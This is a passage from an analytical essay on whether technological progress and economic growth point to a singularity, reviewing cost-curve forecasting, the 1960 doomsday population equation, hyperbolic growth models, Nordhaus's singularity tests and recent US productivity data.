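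Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) report in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* that centrality explains 64% of the variation in the measured rates. That is a strong relationship, but more than a third of the variation remains unexplained. The formula also predicts the logarithm of the rate, so the same error can shift the estimate by a few percentage points for a slow technology and by a hundred for a fast one.

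Singh and colleagues point out that their estimates are distributed much like the measured rates for about 53 other technologies. This supports the finding that most rates are modest, but it doesn't support the estimate for any particular domain. Supply Side Liberal suggests that a better test would be to pick domains at random and measure their progress in detail.

Even perfect estimates wouldn't show whether technology is accelerating, because the study's formula uses a single, constant rate for each domain.

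### A random walk around an exponential

The 53 technologies come from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Farmer and Lafond gathered histories of actual costs for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. This made sense for a study of how improvement continues, but an estimate of how common improvement is should include all 66 histories, about a fifth of which showed no reliable progress.

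Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 50% for transistors and 84% for DNA sequencing, all as continuous rates. Farmer and Lafond assumed that every technology follows the same simple rule:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Without shocks, the cost would fall exponentially, but shocks make it wander from that curve. An upward shock in one year raises the whole future path, because the next year's change starts from the new cost.

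A forecaster who has seen m past yearly changes can estimate μ by averaging them. The variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is then:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from the estimate of μ, which has a variance of K²/m. An error in this yearly rate is multiplied by the horizon, so it adds variance in proportion to τ².

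Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the 33 earlier yearly changes gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2024, eleven years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.1), or about 27 cents. The forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(11 + 121/33) = 0.57 on the logarithmic scale, so the 95% range runs from about 9 cents to 84 cents.

Chinese wholesale prices at the end of 2024 were about 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars, just below that range. But Farmer and Lafond had found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. Their full model allows for this and gives a wider range, from 6 cents to $1.24, that includes the actual price. A range that wide is of limited use to someone planning a power station, but it accurately reflects how uncertain a steady trend is after a decade.

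The researchers tested the model by forecasting later results from the data available at past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the model predicted.

The model also gives a reason to distrust apparent changes in a technology's rate of improvement. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year on average, with K = 0.10, which is typical for that rate. The difference between its average rates in two successive decades has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. By chance alone, about one such technology in eleven would improve at least six percentage points faster in the second decade, for example going from 7% to 13% a year. Among fifty such technologies, we would expect four or five apparent accelerations of this size and as many slowdowns.

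### Wright's law and Moore's law

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already compared rival laws of progress using a similar collection of 62 technologies. The collection included every technology for which the researchers could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data.

In its general form, Moore's law is that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, the experience curve that fits solar panels, relates cost to cumulative production. A third law, proposed by the engineer Goddard, relates cost only to the current year's production, which would mean that progress comes from economies of scale. The researchers also tested combinations of these laws.

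Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. Goddard's law was less accurate for short-range forecasts. One formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law over Moore's. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

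The two laws are hard to tell apart because, as with solar panels, they predict the same price curve when production grows at a steady rate, which Nagy and colleagues found it usually does. The laws' predictions differ only when that rate changes. If production growth suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate.

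The Second World War provided such a case, because governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of weapons. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military products which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. This suggests that a surge in production can speed up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone would predict.

Nagy and colleagues also found exponential improvement outside computing, contrary to a common belief. They quote Bill Gates as saying that such improvement "is rare" and that information technology has spoiled us. In their data, computer hardware improves unusually fast, but beer and gas pipelines also improve exponentially, at slower rates. This weakens the critics' suggestion that exponential progress is peculiar to computing. It does little to support the argument for a singularity, because the researchers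 found a strong tendency toward constant growth rates, apart from the long-run acceleration in information technology.

### Sudden jumps

Smooth curves can hide abrupt advances. The research group AI Impacts looked for them in 37 technological trends, measuring each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten clear jumps of more than a hundred years' progress and another five of between ten and a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated 2020) counts 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

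*AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* measures a sudden advance by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. One of the largest came in 1858, when the first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by 2,085 years. The cable failed within weeks, and its replacement in 1866 counts as a further jump of 1,335 years. Penicillin, by contrast, did not cause a jump of even ten years in the reduction of American deaths from syphilis.

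Measuring jumps in years of past progress exaggerates them in slow fields. A century of progress is a gain of just 11% for a measure that improves by 0.1% a year, but a more than 400-trillion-fold gain for one that improves by 40% a year. The ships that carried messages had sped up so slowly that almost any electrical message would have counted as a jump of many centuries.

AI Impacts did not choose its trends at random, so its search also can't show how common jumps are. A jump raises the level of a technology, but the yearly rate of improvement may then return to its old value, so a jump is not itself an acceleration in the sense that matters here.

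Smaller bursts seem to be normal. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the top 1% of products and looked for years in which it improved by at least 26%. Of these bursts, 78% lasted only one year. On average, the first year of a burst brought 79% of the total improvement over that year and the next two.

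Part of this pattern comes from the method. M'Hamdi and Jeong track the best performance to date, which can only rise or stay flat, and they start each three-year window with a large gain. Still, their results show how easily a few years of data can mislead. If a component's performance doubles in one year and then stays flat for five, it improves by about 12% a year on average. Measured over only the first year, the rate would be 100%, and over only the next five it would be zero.

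### Could the data have shown a slow acceleration?

A good fit to a constant rate is evidence against acceleration only if the data are sufficient to detect a rising rate. Data on a single technology usually aren't. With T yearly changes, the standard error of an estimated yearly rise in the rate is K√(12/(T³ − T)), where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, assumed independent. If K is 0.10 and T is 20, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points a year. For the estimated rise to equal two standard errors, the rate would have to increase by about 15 percentage points in twenty years, for example from 10% to 25%.

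Kurzweil's claims for computing imply a much slower rise in the growth rate. In his 2001 data, the rate tripled over about seventy years. At that pace, a technology improving by 10% a year would be improving by just under 14% a year two decades later, and a twenty-year record would almost never be enough to detect the difference.

Pooling many technologies makes a general acceleration easier to detect. If the shocks to 53 technologies were independent, a general rise of about two points in twenty years would be detectable, and so would an acceleration like Kurzweil's. But 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and changes in energy prices affect many of these at once. If the 53 histories contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the rise would have to be about five points to be detectable. Much of the chemical data also comes from a 1972 book,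 so it doesn't cover the past half-century.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts provide some indirect evidence about acceleration. If improvement rates were generally rising, forecasts based on past rates should have been too pessimistic. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Further ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast, the opposite of what acceleration would produce. However, few technologies had records long enough to test these longer forecasts.

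The forecasts also became more accurate when the researchers used up to sixteen past changes instead of four. If rates had been changing quickly, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. Together these results are evidence against a large, general acceleration within existing technologies, but they can't rule out a slow one.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that information about products and manufacturers did not improve forecasts of the next advance in 204 measures, but they did not test whether advances were becoming more frequent. Epoch AI tested for acceleration, but only in AI. Lafond's review of the field, *Forecasting Technological Progress*, lists a paper called *Is Technology Diffusion Accelerating?* as still in progress, but that paper concerns how quickly people adopt technologies, not how quickly the technologies improve.

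### When a faster technology takes over

Progress could also accelerate without any single technology speeding up. Suppose an old technology improves at a constant 3% a year and a new one at a constant 20%, both compounded continuously, and the new one starts out a hundred times worse. The new one catches up after ln(100)/(0.20 − 0.03), or about 27 years. From then on, the best available product improves by 20% a year instead of 3%.

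Supply Side Liberal uses similar reasoning to explain how steady progress in narrow fields could cause sudden changes in the wider economy. People switch to a new technology only when it is clearly better than the old one, and then many switch at about the same time. Kurzweil's successive paradigms could bend a curve upward in the same way.

Cost histories like those of Nagy and colleagues each follow a single technology, so they can't show whether newer technologies improve faster than older ones. A proper test would compare technologies that do the same job but began in different decades. The technologies that improved fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data, such as transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing, are fairly young, but young technologies don't always improve quickly. Nuclear and solar power both came into practical use in the late 1950s, but only solar became much cheaper.

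## Do population and output point to a singularity?

World population and economic output reflect every technology, fast or slow, so nobody has to choose which ones to count. Both are also measured in standard units, people and dollars. Over the long run, both have grown at rising percentage rates, and one famous formula for population implied a singularity in November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

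In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The formula divides by zero when t reaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The three researchers called this date "doomsday". Time reported that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population and used the equation to get attention.

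For 1960, the formula divides 179 billion by 66.87^0.99 (about 64), which gives 2.8 billion people. The actual population was about 3 billion. For 2020, it divides 179 billion by 6.87^0.99 (about 6.7), which gives 27 billion, more than three times the actual population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
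| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.2 |

The formula tracked world population well for more than thirty years. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it in *Science* in 1987, in a paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the two curves diverged around 2000.

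But population growth had stopped accelerating long before. The formula's yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it was 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, dropped below the formula's in the mid-1970s and is now under 1%. Because population had started out above the formula's figure, the total took about twenty more years to fall below it. Anyone who checked only the total in 1987 would have thought growth was still accelerating, two decades after it had stopped.

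The three researchers also calculated that Charlemagne, using the formula and the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Kelly complained that the date implied by Kurzweil's milestone chart simply moves forward with the observer. If the researchers' calculations were right, their date did not move this way, but the forecast still failed.

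### More people, more ideas

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that human populations instead grow faster as they get larger, because people can communicate and work together against nature, and a larger population may do this better. In the notation of the first section, the exponent φ in their equation is 2.01, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

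The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in 1993. In it, world output is Y = A·p^a, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and a is less than 1 because land is fixed. If people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income per person is back at that level. Better technology then raises population rather than income per person, and population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology.

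Suppose each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, which everyone else can then copy. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, and so is the growth rate of population. That makes φ equal to 2, almost exactly what von Foerster found. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, points out that in Kremer's model the factors together can produce a singularity even if none could alone.

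Kremer also had some evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans reconnected them after 1500, the regions with larger populations had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This ranking fits the theory, but with so few cases, other explanations are possible.

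The loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that new ideas had once led to more people, but fertility fell as living standards rose. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. People kept having ideas, and the gains went into higher incomes.

The end of hyperbolic population growth is therefore weaker evidence against a future acceleration than it looks. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in fertility explains both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth in income per person that the richest countries have had for the past 150. Societies could once use output to raise more workers, but now they mostly can't. If AI could do the work of people, companies could use output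 to build more workers, and the feedback between output and the number of workers could resume. In that case, we can use the population data to identify the conditions acceleration needs, but not to predict whether AI will meet them.

### Growth modes or one smooth curve?

Economists have interpreted the long history of world output in two ways. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees a sequence of separate modes, each with steady exponential growth. In a 2000 paper, he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every six years under industry. The world as a whole has grown more slowly than the industrial rate because it still mixes industry with farming.

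Each mode in this account grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next change were as large, the economy would start doubling every week or two. Hanson said the data only weakly suggest that such a mode could arrive within a century, and his caution is fair because the data contain just two transitions. In an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he found it hard to see how any single technology could make the economy grow that fast, though all new technologies together might.

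Kremer and Roodman instead fit one smooth hyperbola. Roodman, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, let random shocks push output above or below the curve. In his fit, each doubling of world output multiplies its growth rate by about 1.46 (2^0.55). *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

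We can roughly reproduce that date. If the growth rate r is proportional to output to the power B, the time left until the singularity is 1/(B × r). Roodman's model implied growth of about 7% for 2020, so with B at 0.55 the wait is 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or 26 years, which gives 2046. But the world economy had been growing by about 3% a year. With 3%, the same formula gives 61 years, or a date around 2081. If growth stays at 3%, the predicted date moves one year later every year.

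The model predicts that an explosion is nearly certain, which Roodman calls implausible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy tends toward instability in the long run, rather than the steady growth of the past century. When he adds the depletion of natural resources to the model, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse.

Neither reading fits the industrial era much better than the other, so the choice between them depends on earlier growth. A hyperbola implies that the growth rate rose gradually between the spread of farming and about 1500, while Hanson's modes imply that it stayed roughly flat. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and long-run risk, objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data for those millennia are too poor to tell.

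Most estimates of ancient output depend on population figures, which are themselves uncertain. Published estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million people for the year 1, and from about 250 million to 350 million for the year 1000. Population could therefore have grown by as much as 0.07% a year over that millennium or shrunk by as much as 0.05% a year. Researchers multiply these figures by a guess at income per person, so the estimates of world output contain little independent information.

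A reply in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that Garfinkel's objection bears mainly on whether growth was exactly proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. Any exponent B above zero still leads to a singularity when projected forward. That is correct, but the exponent is meaningful only if a single curve is the right description of past growth, and poor data make that hard to establish too. *A note on historical economic growth* argues from the feedback between people and ideas that this century could be unusually important, and it calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

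The data since 1950, which are better, favour Hanson's account. Growth rates in the richest countries have been steady or falling, as expected within one of his growth modes. If growth were hyperbolic, they would have risen several times over.

### How a fast sector gets lost in the economy

Computing and AI have improved much faster than the economy has grown. This can happen when the fast-improving sector is a small share of spending. If people spend 10% of their money on a sector whose productivity rises by 40% a year and 90% on one where it rises by 1%, overall productivity grows by 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9% a year, as long as the shares stay fixed.

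The sectors' shares of spending may not stay fixed, because the fast sector's products keep getting cheaper. If people buy only a little more of them, total spending on them falls, and overall growth falls toward 1%. If people buy enough more to raise total spending on them, overall growth rises toward 40%.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how strongly people shift their purchases toward whatever becomes cheaper. In this basket, the fast sector's relative price falls each year to 1.01/1.40, or 72%, of its previous level. Spending on the fast sector relative to the other sector therefore changes by a factor of 0.72^(1 − ε) each year.

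| Elasticity | Fast sector's share after 20 years | Overall growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 7.9% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 30% |

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for this effect in American consumer spending since 1929, divided into 89 categories. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose as its prices fell. Nordhaus also notes that consumers alone can't cause a singularity, because even if they spent everything on the fastest-growing sector, growth would only match that sector's rate.

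### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), made a similar argument about computing in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He asked what a thousandfold increase in computing power over twenty years would mean. Computers might do the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink to nothing. Or they might take over one activity after another, and each would then start to improve at the pace of Moore's law. This had happened in communications around 1990, when productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%.

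The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. As in the basket, computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Growth continues at its familiar pace only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

On 29 November, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. The price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, has fallen enormously, and demand is growing fast. Quiggin asks whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave many others almost unchanged, so that investors lose most of their money. He finds this second outcome a bit more plausible at the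 moment, citing a chart that shows spending on tokens has levelled off.

A few decades of ordinary growth don't require the knife-edge elasticity of exactly 1. In the table above, elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 still leave the fast sector with a modest share after twenty years.

There may also be a reason for the elasticity to stay near 1. In 2005 Quiggin suggested that many problems could be like weather forecasting, where each improvement of the same size requires a multiple of the previous computing power. Suppose that C units of computing are worth v·ln C to a user, so every doubling is worth the same amount. At a price of p per unit, the user buys more until v/C equals p. Spending, pC, then equals v whatever the price, and the elasticity is exactly 1. AI would fit this pattern if each doubling of computing power brought a similar gain in ability and each gain were worth about the same,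 but not if one more gain let a model replace a whole occupation.

AI companies' revenue has multiplied while the price of a given level of ability has dropped, which suggests an elasticity well above 1, but models have also improved and many people have started using them, and both would have raised spending even at a constant price. A few months of flat spending on tokens is no better a measure of the elasticity.

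The same reasoning explains why someone can expect both extremely capable AI and ordinary economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require rapid automation across the whole economy, including research, along with enough investors and buyers. People would also have to keep spending heavily on the automated products rather than shift their money to scarce materials, messy jobs or services they want from a human.

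Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 or 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, and even that would double incomes in about 15 years. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus argues that a singularity has to come from production. His model has two inputs, labour and rapidly improving "information capital" such as computers and software. If companies can easily replace labour with this capital, they do so more and more. Eventually almost all output comes from capital, and companies can use that output to build more capital.

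In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, but the economy becomes so large that by year 80 wages are rising 200% a year. Hanson remarked in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

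This curve eventually becomes a double exponential, so output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy whose output would become infinite at a finite date, because production generates data, the data make capital more productive, and the extra capital generates more data.

Nordhaus derived six tests from his model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

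A singularity requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above 1. Nordhaus found it so close to 1 that the data couldn't show whether it was above or below.

If the economy were approaching a singularity, productivity growth should be rising. It rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s but then slowed sharply, so this evidence does not point to a singularity.

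If a singularity is approaching, capital should take a growing share of national income, and after 2000 its share rose by nearly half a percentage point a year. At that pace, capital's share would pass 80% around 2100, the level at which growth in the simulation exceeds 20% a year. Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the increase.

The ratio of capital to output should also rise faster and faster, but it had been falling slowly since 1960.

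If a singularity were approaching, computers, software and other information capital should make up a rising share of all capital. Their share was rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, but information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

The last test is whether official statistics have missed large improvements in information technology. If they have, the industries that use it should appear to be getting more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

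Two tests therefore weakly supported a coming singularity, three went against it, and one was unclear. The final version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), reached the same conclusion with a slightly different list of tests. A forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports that two more tests failed because prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly and wage growth was slowing.

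Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated the exercise with twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. It dropped the test of the capital-to-output ratio because an economy that ran on improving machines would get more output from each one, which could lower the ratio. In July 2026 it rated six indicators as neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Four others, including interest rates and electricity generation, gave mild evidence for a transformation. The remaining two, capital's share of income and the share of business capital made up of software and research, gave strong evidence.

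The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if any trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator can therefore count as "strong" evidence even if it has only kept rising at its old pace. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical trends.

Capital's share of output has risen about as slowly as Nordhaus projected. Workers received 52.7% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If the remaining 47.3% grew at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096.

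However, his tests extend past trends in a straight line, while in his own simulation growth changes slowly for decades and then very quickly. The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way, but much weaker evidence about when one might occur.

### Productivity before and during the AI years

Productivity grew slowly in the decades when computing improved fastest. The economist Robert Gordon estimated in 2016 that American total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, rose by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 but only about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. It recovered to about 1% during the internet boom, then slowed to about 0.4% between 2004 and 2014. Nordhaus, using official figures for the business sector, found a higher rate of 1.0% for 2000 to 2014, but no acceleration either.

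Recent figures are better. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate, which put growth in output per hour at an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on a single quarter. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4%.

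| Period | Growth in American output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but only to its average since the Second World War. Manufacturing productivity has hardly grown since 2019.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the improvement. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the gains are now arriving. He argues that productivity rises only after companies have spent years investing in a new technology and reorganising around it. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. The economy kept growing even though officials cut their count of new jobs that year from 584,000 to 181,000.

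Philip Luck, an economist at the think tank CSIS, explains the same combination of growth and weak hiring differently. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that companies kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their numbers fall. The industries that had held on to the most workers later cut back the most. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back the most, or which became more productive up to 2024.

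Luck adds that output growth rose to about 5% a year during the internet boom, whereas recently output has grown at its usual pace with a smaller increase in hours worked. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard companies work their staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

Luck has the stronger case for the years up to 2024, because he compares industries while Brynjolfsson relies mainly on national totals. But his industry data stop before AI agents could do hours of work on their own, so they are of limited use for judging 2026. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% with no change in hours worked, which looks more like the 1990s. Several more quarters like that would favour Brynjolfsson.

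AI use was probably too limited until recently to have a large effect. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts the share of American work hours involving generative AI at 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI saved a quarter of that time, and people spent the saved time on equally useful work, output per hour would be about 1.4% higher. That is a little over half a percentage point a year over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which economists would struggle to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

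The statistics could also miss much of what AI does. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports the Nobel-winning economist Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. GDP records what people pay, so it can fall when a free chatbot answer replaces a $200 consultation, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to it.

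Unmeasured gains of this kind would make growth look slower than it is, but some kinds of singularity would still show up in the statistics. In the models of Nordhaus and of *Data-Driven Automation*, growth explodes because machines produce more machines. That would take factories, data centres and power stations, which statisticians can count. Stanford's indicators for July 2026 showed American energy use growing at its usual rate and electricity generation growing only slightly faster than usual.

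## Is each advance getting harder to find?

Productivity has grown slowly in recent decades even though research spending has risen. One explanation is that people make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Progress would then tend to slow itself down, whereas Kurzweil argues that each advance makes the next one easier. Both effects can be real, so the question is which is stronger.

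### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this effect the "complexity brake". In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example was the brain. Computer memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but they wrote that evolution had refined every neural circuit individually (quoted in Kling, *The Complexity Brake*). Kling thinks the brake also applies to cancer and macroeconomics.

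According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that this software required a deep understanding of cognition, and that the complexity brake would prevent scientists from gaining that understanding on Kurzweil's schedule.

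Replying to Allen in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he estimated that half of that describes the brain. He reasoned that this is too little information to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs.

This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit has its own design. But a short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries.

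Allen and Greaves were wrong about what AI needed. Developers built today's language models without a detailed understanding of the brain, so the brake on neuroscience didn't stop them. The same brake could still slow most other fields, but we would have to measure their progress to find out.

### Inventions per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005), a physicist at an American naval research centre, tried to measure the slowdown for technology as a whole. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a chronology, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided the number of events each year by world population. He reasoned that this rate should rise exponentially if technology had no limit, because people would have ever more technology to build on, but should follow a bell curve if technology were approaching a limit.

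His fitted curve peaked in 1873. He calculated from the curve that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

The table applies his formula to the world's population at various dates.

| Year | Population, billions | Events per billion people | Events worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 22 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 41 |
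| 2000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 22 |

Only the rate per person peaked in 1873. The number of events kept rising for about another century, and Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth.

The total is better for judging how fast technology changes people's lives. Judging how hard inventions are to make requires the number per inventor, and world population is a poor stand-in for the number of inventors. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population, which would lower Huebner's rate even if each of them were as productive as ever. But the number of professional researchers has grown much faster than the population, so a rate per researcher would probably have fallen even more steeply than Huebner's.

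The chronology may also miss recent work. In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, says that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", in computing processes that people don't notice. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) gives the example of a Model T and a Toyota Prius, which count as the same invention although the technology inside them is very different. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005) quotes Smart's suggestion that people become less interested in new technology as it satisfies more of their needs.

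Huebner replied that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it. But a reference book has a limited number of pages, so a century with ten times as many inventions is unlikely to get ten times as many entries. The chronology also isn't very selective, since it lists 37 events involving Space Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. By that standard, 22 events for the whole world in 2026 is implausibly few.

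Other chronologies show a similar pattern. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But the compilers may share a bias, as may those who compiled the lists of milestones.

Huebner's second measure, American patents per resident, peaked in 1916. His last data point was an average for the 1990s, and Smart found that newer figures had again reached 95% of the peak. By 2019 the rate had passed it. The US Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to American residents that year, or roughly 510 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the peak in Huebner's chart. The patent record no longer looks like a bell curve, although changes in patent law and company strategy may explain much of the rise.

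### More researchers for the same growth

A better measure compares progress with the research that went into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. This includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to weaker researchers if they earn less.

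If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. The economists tested this assumption for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole American economy.

| Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
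| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yield, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yield, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Cancer survival, all publications | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
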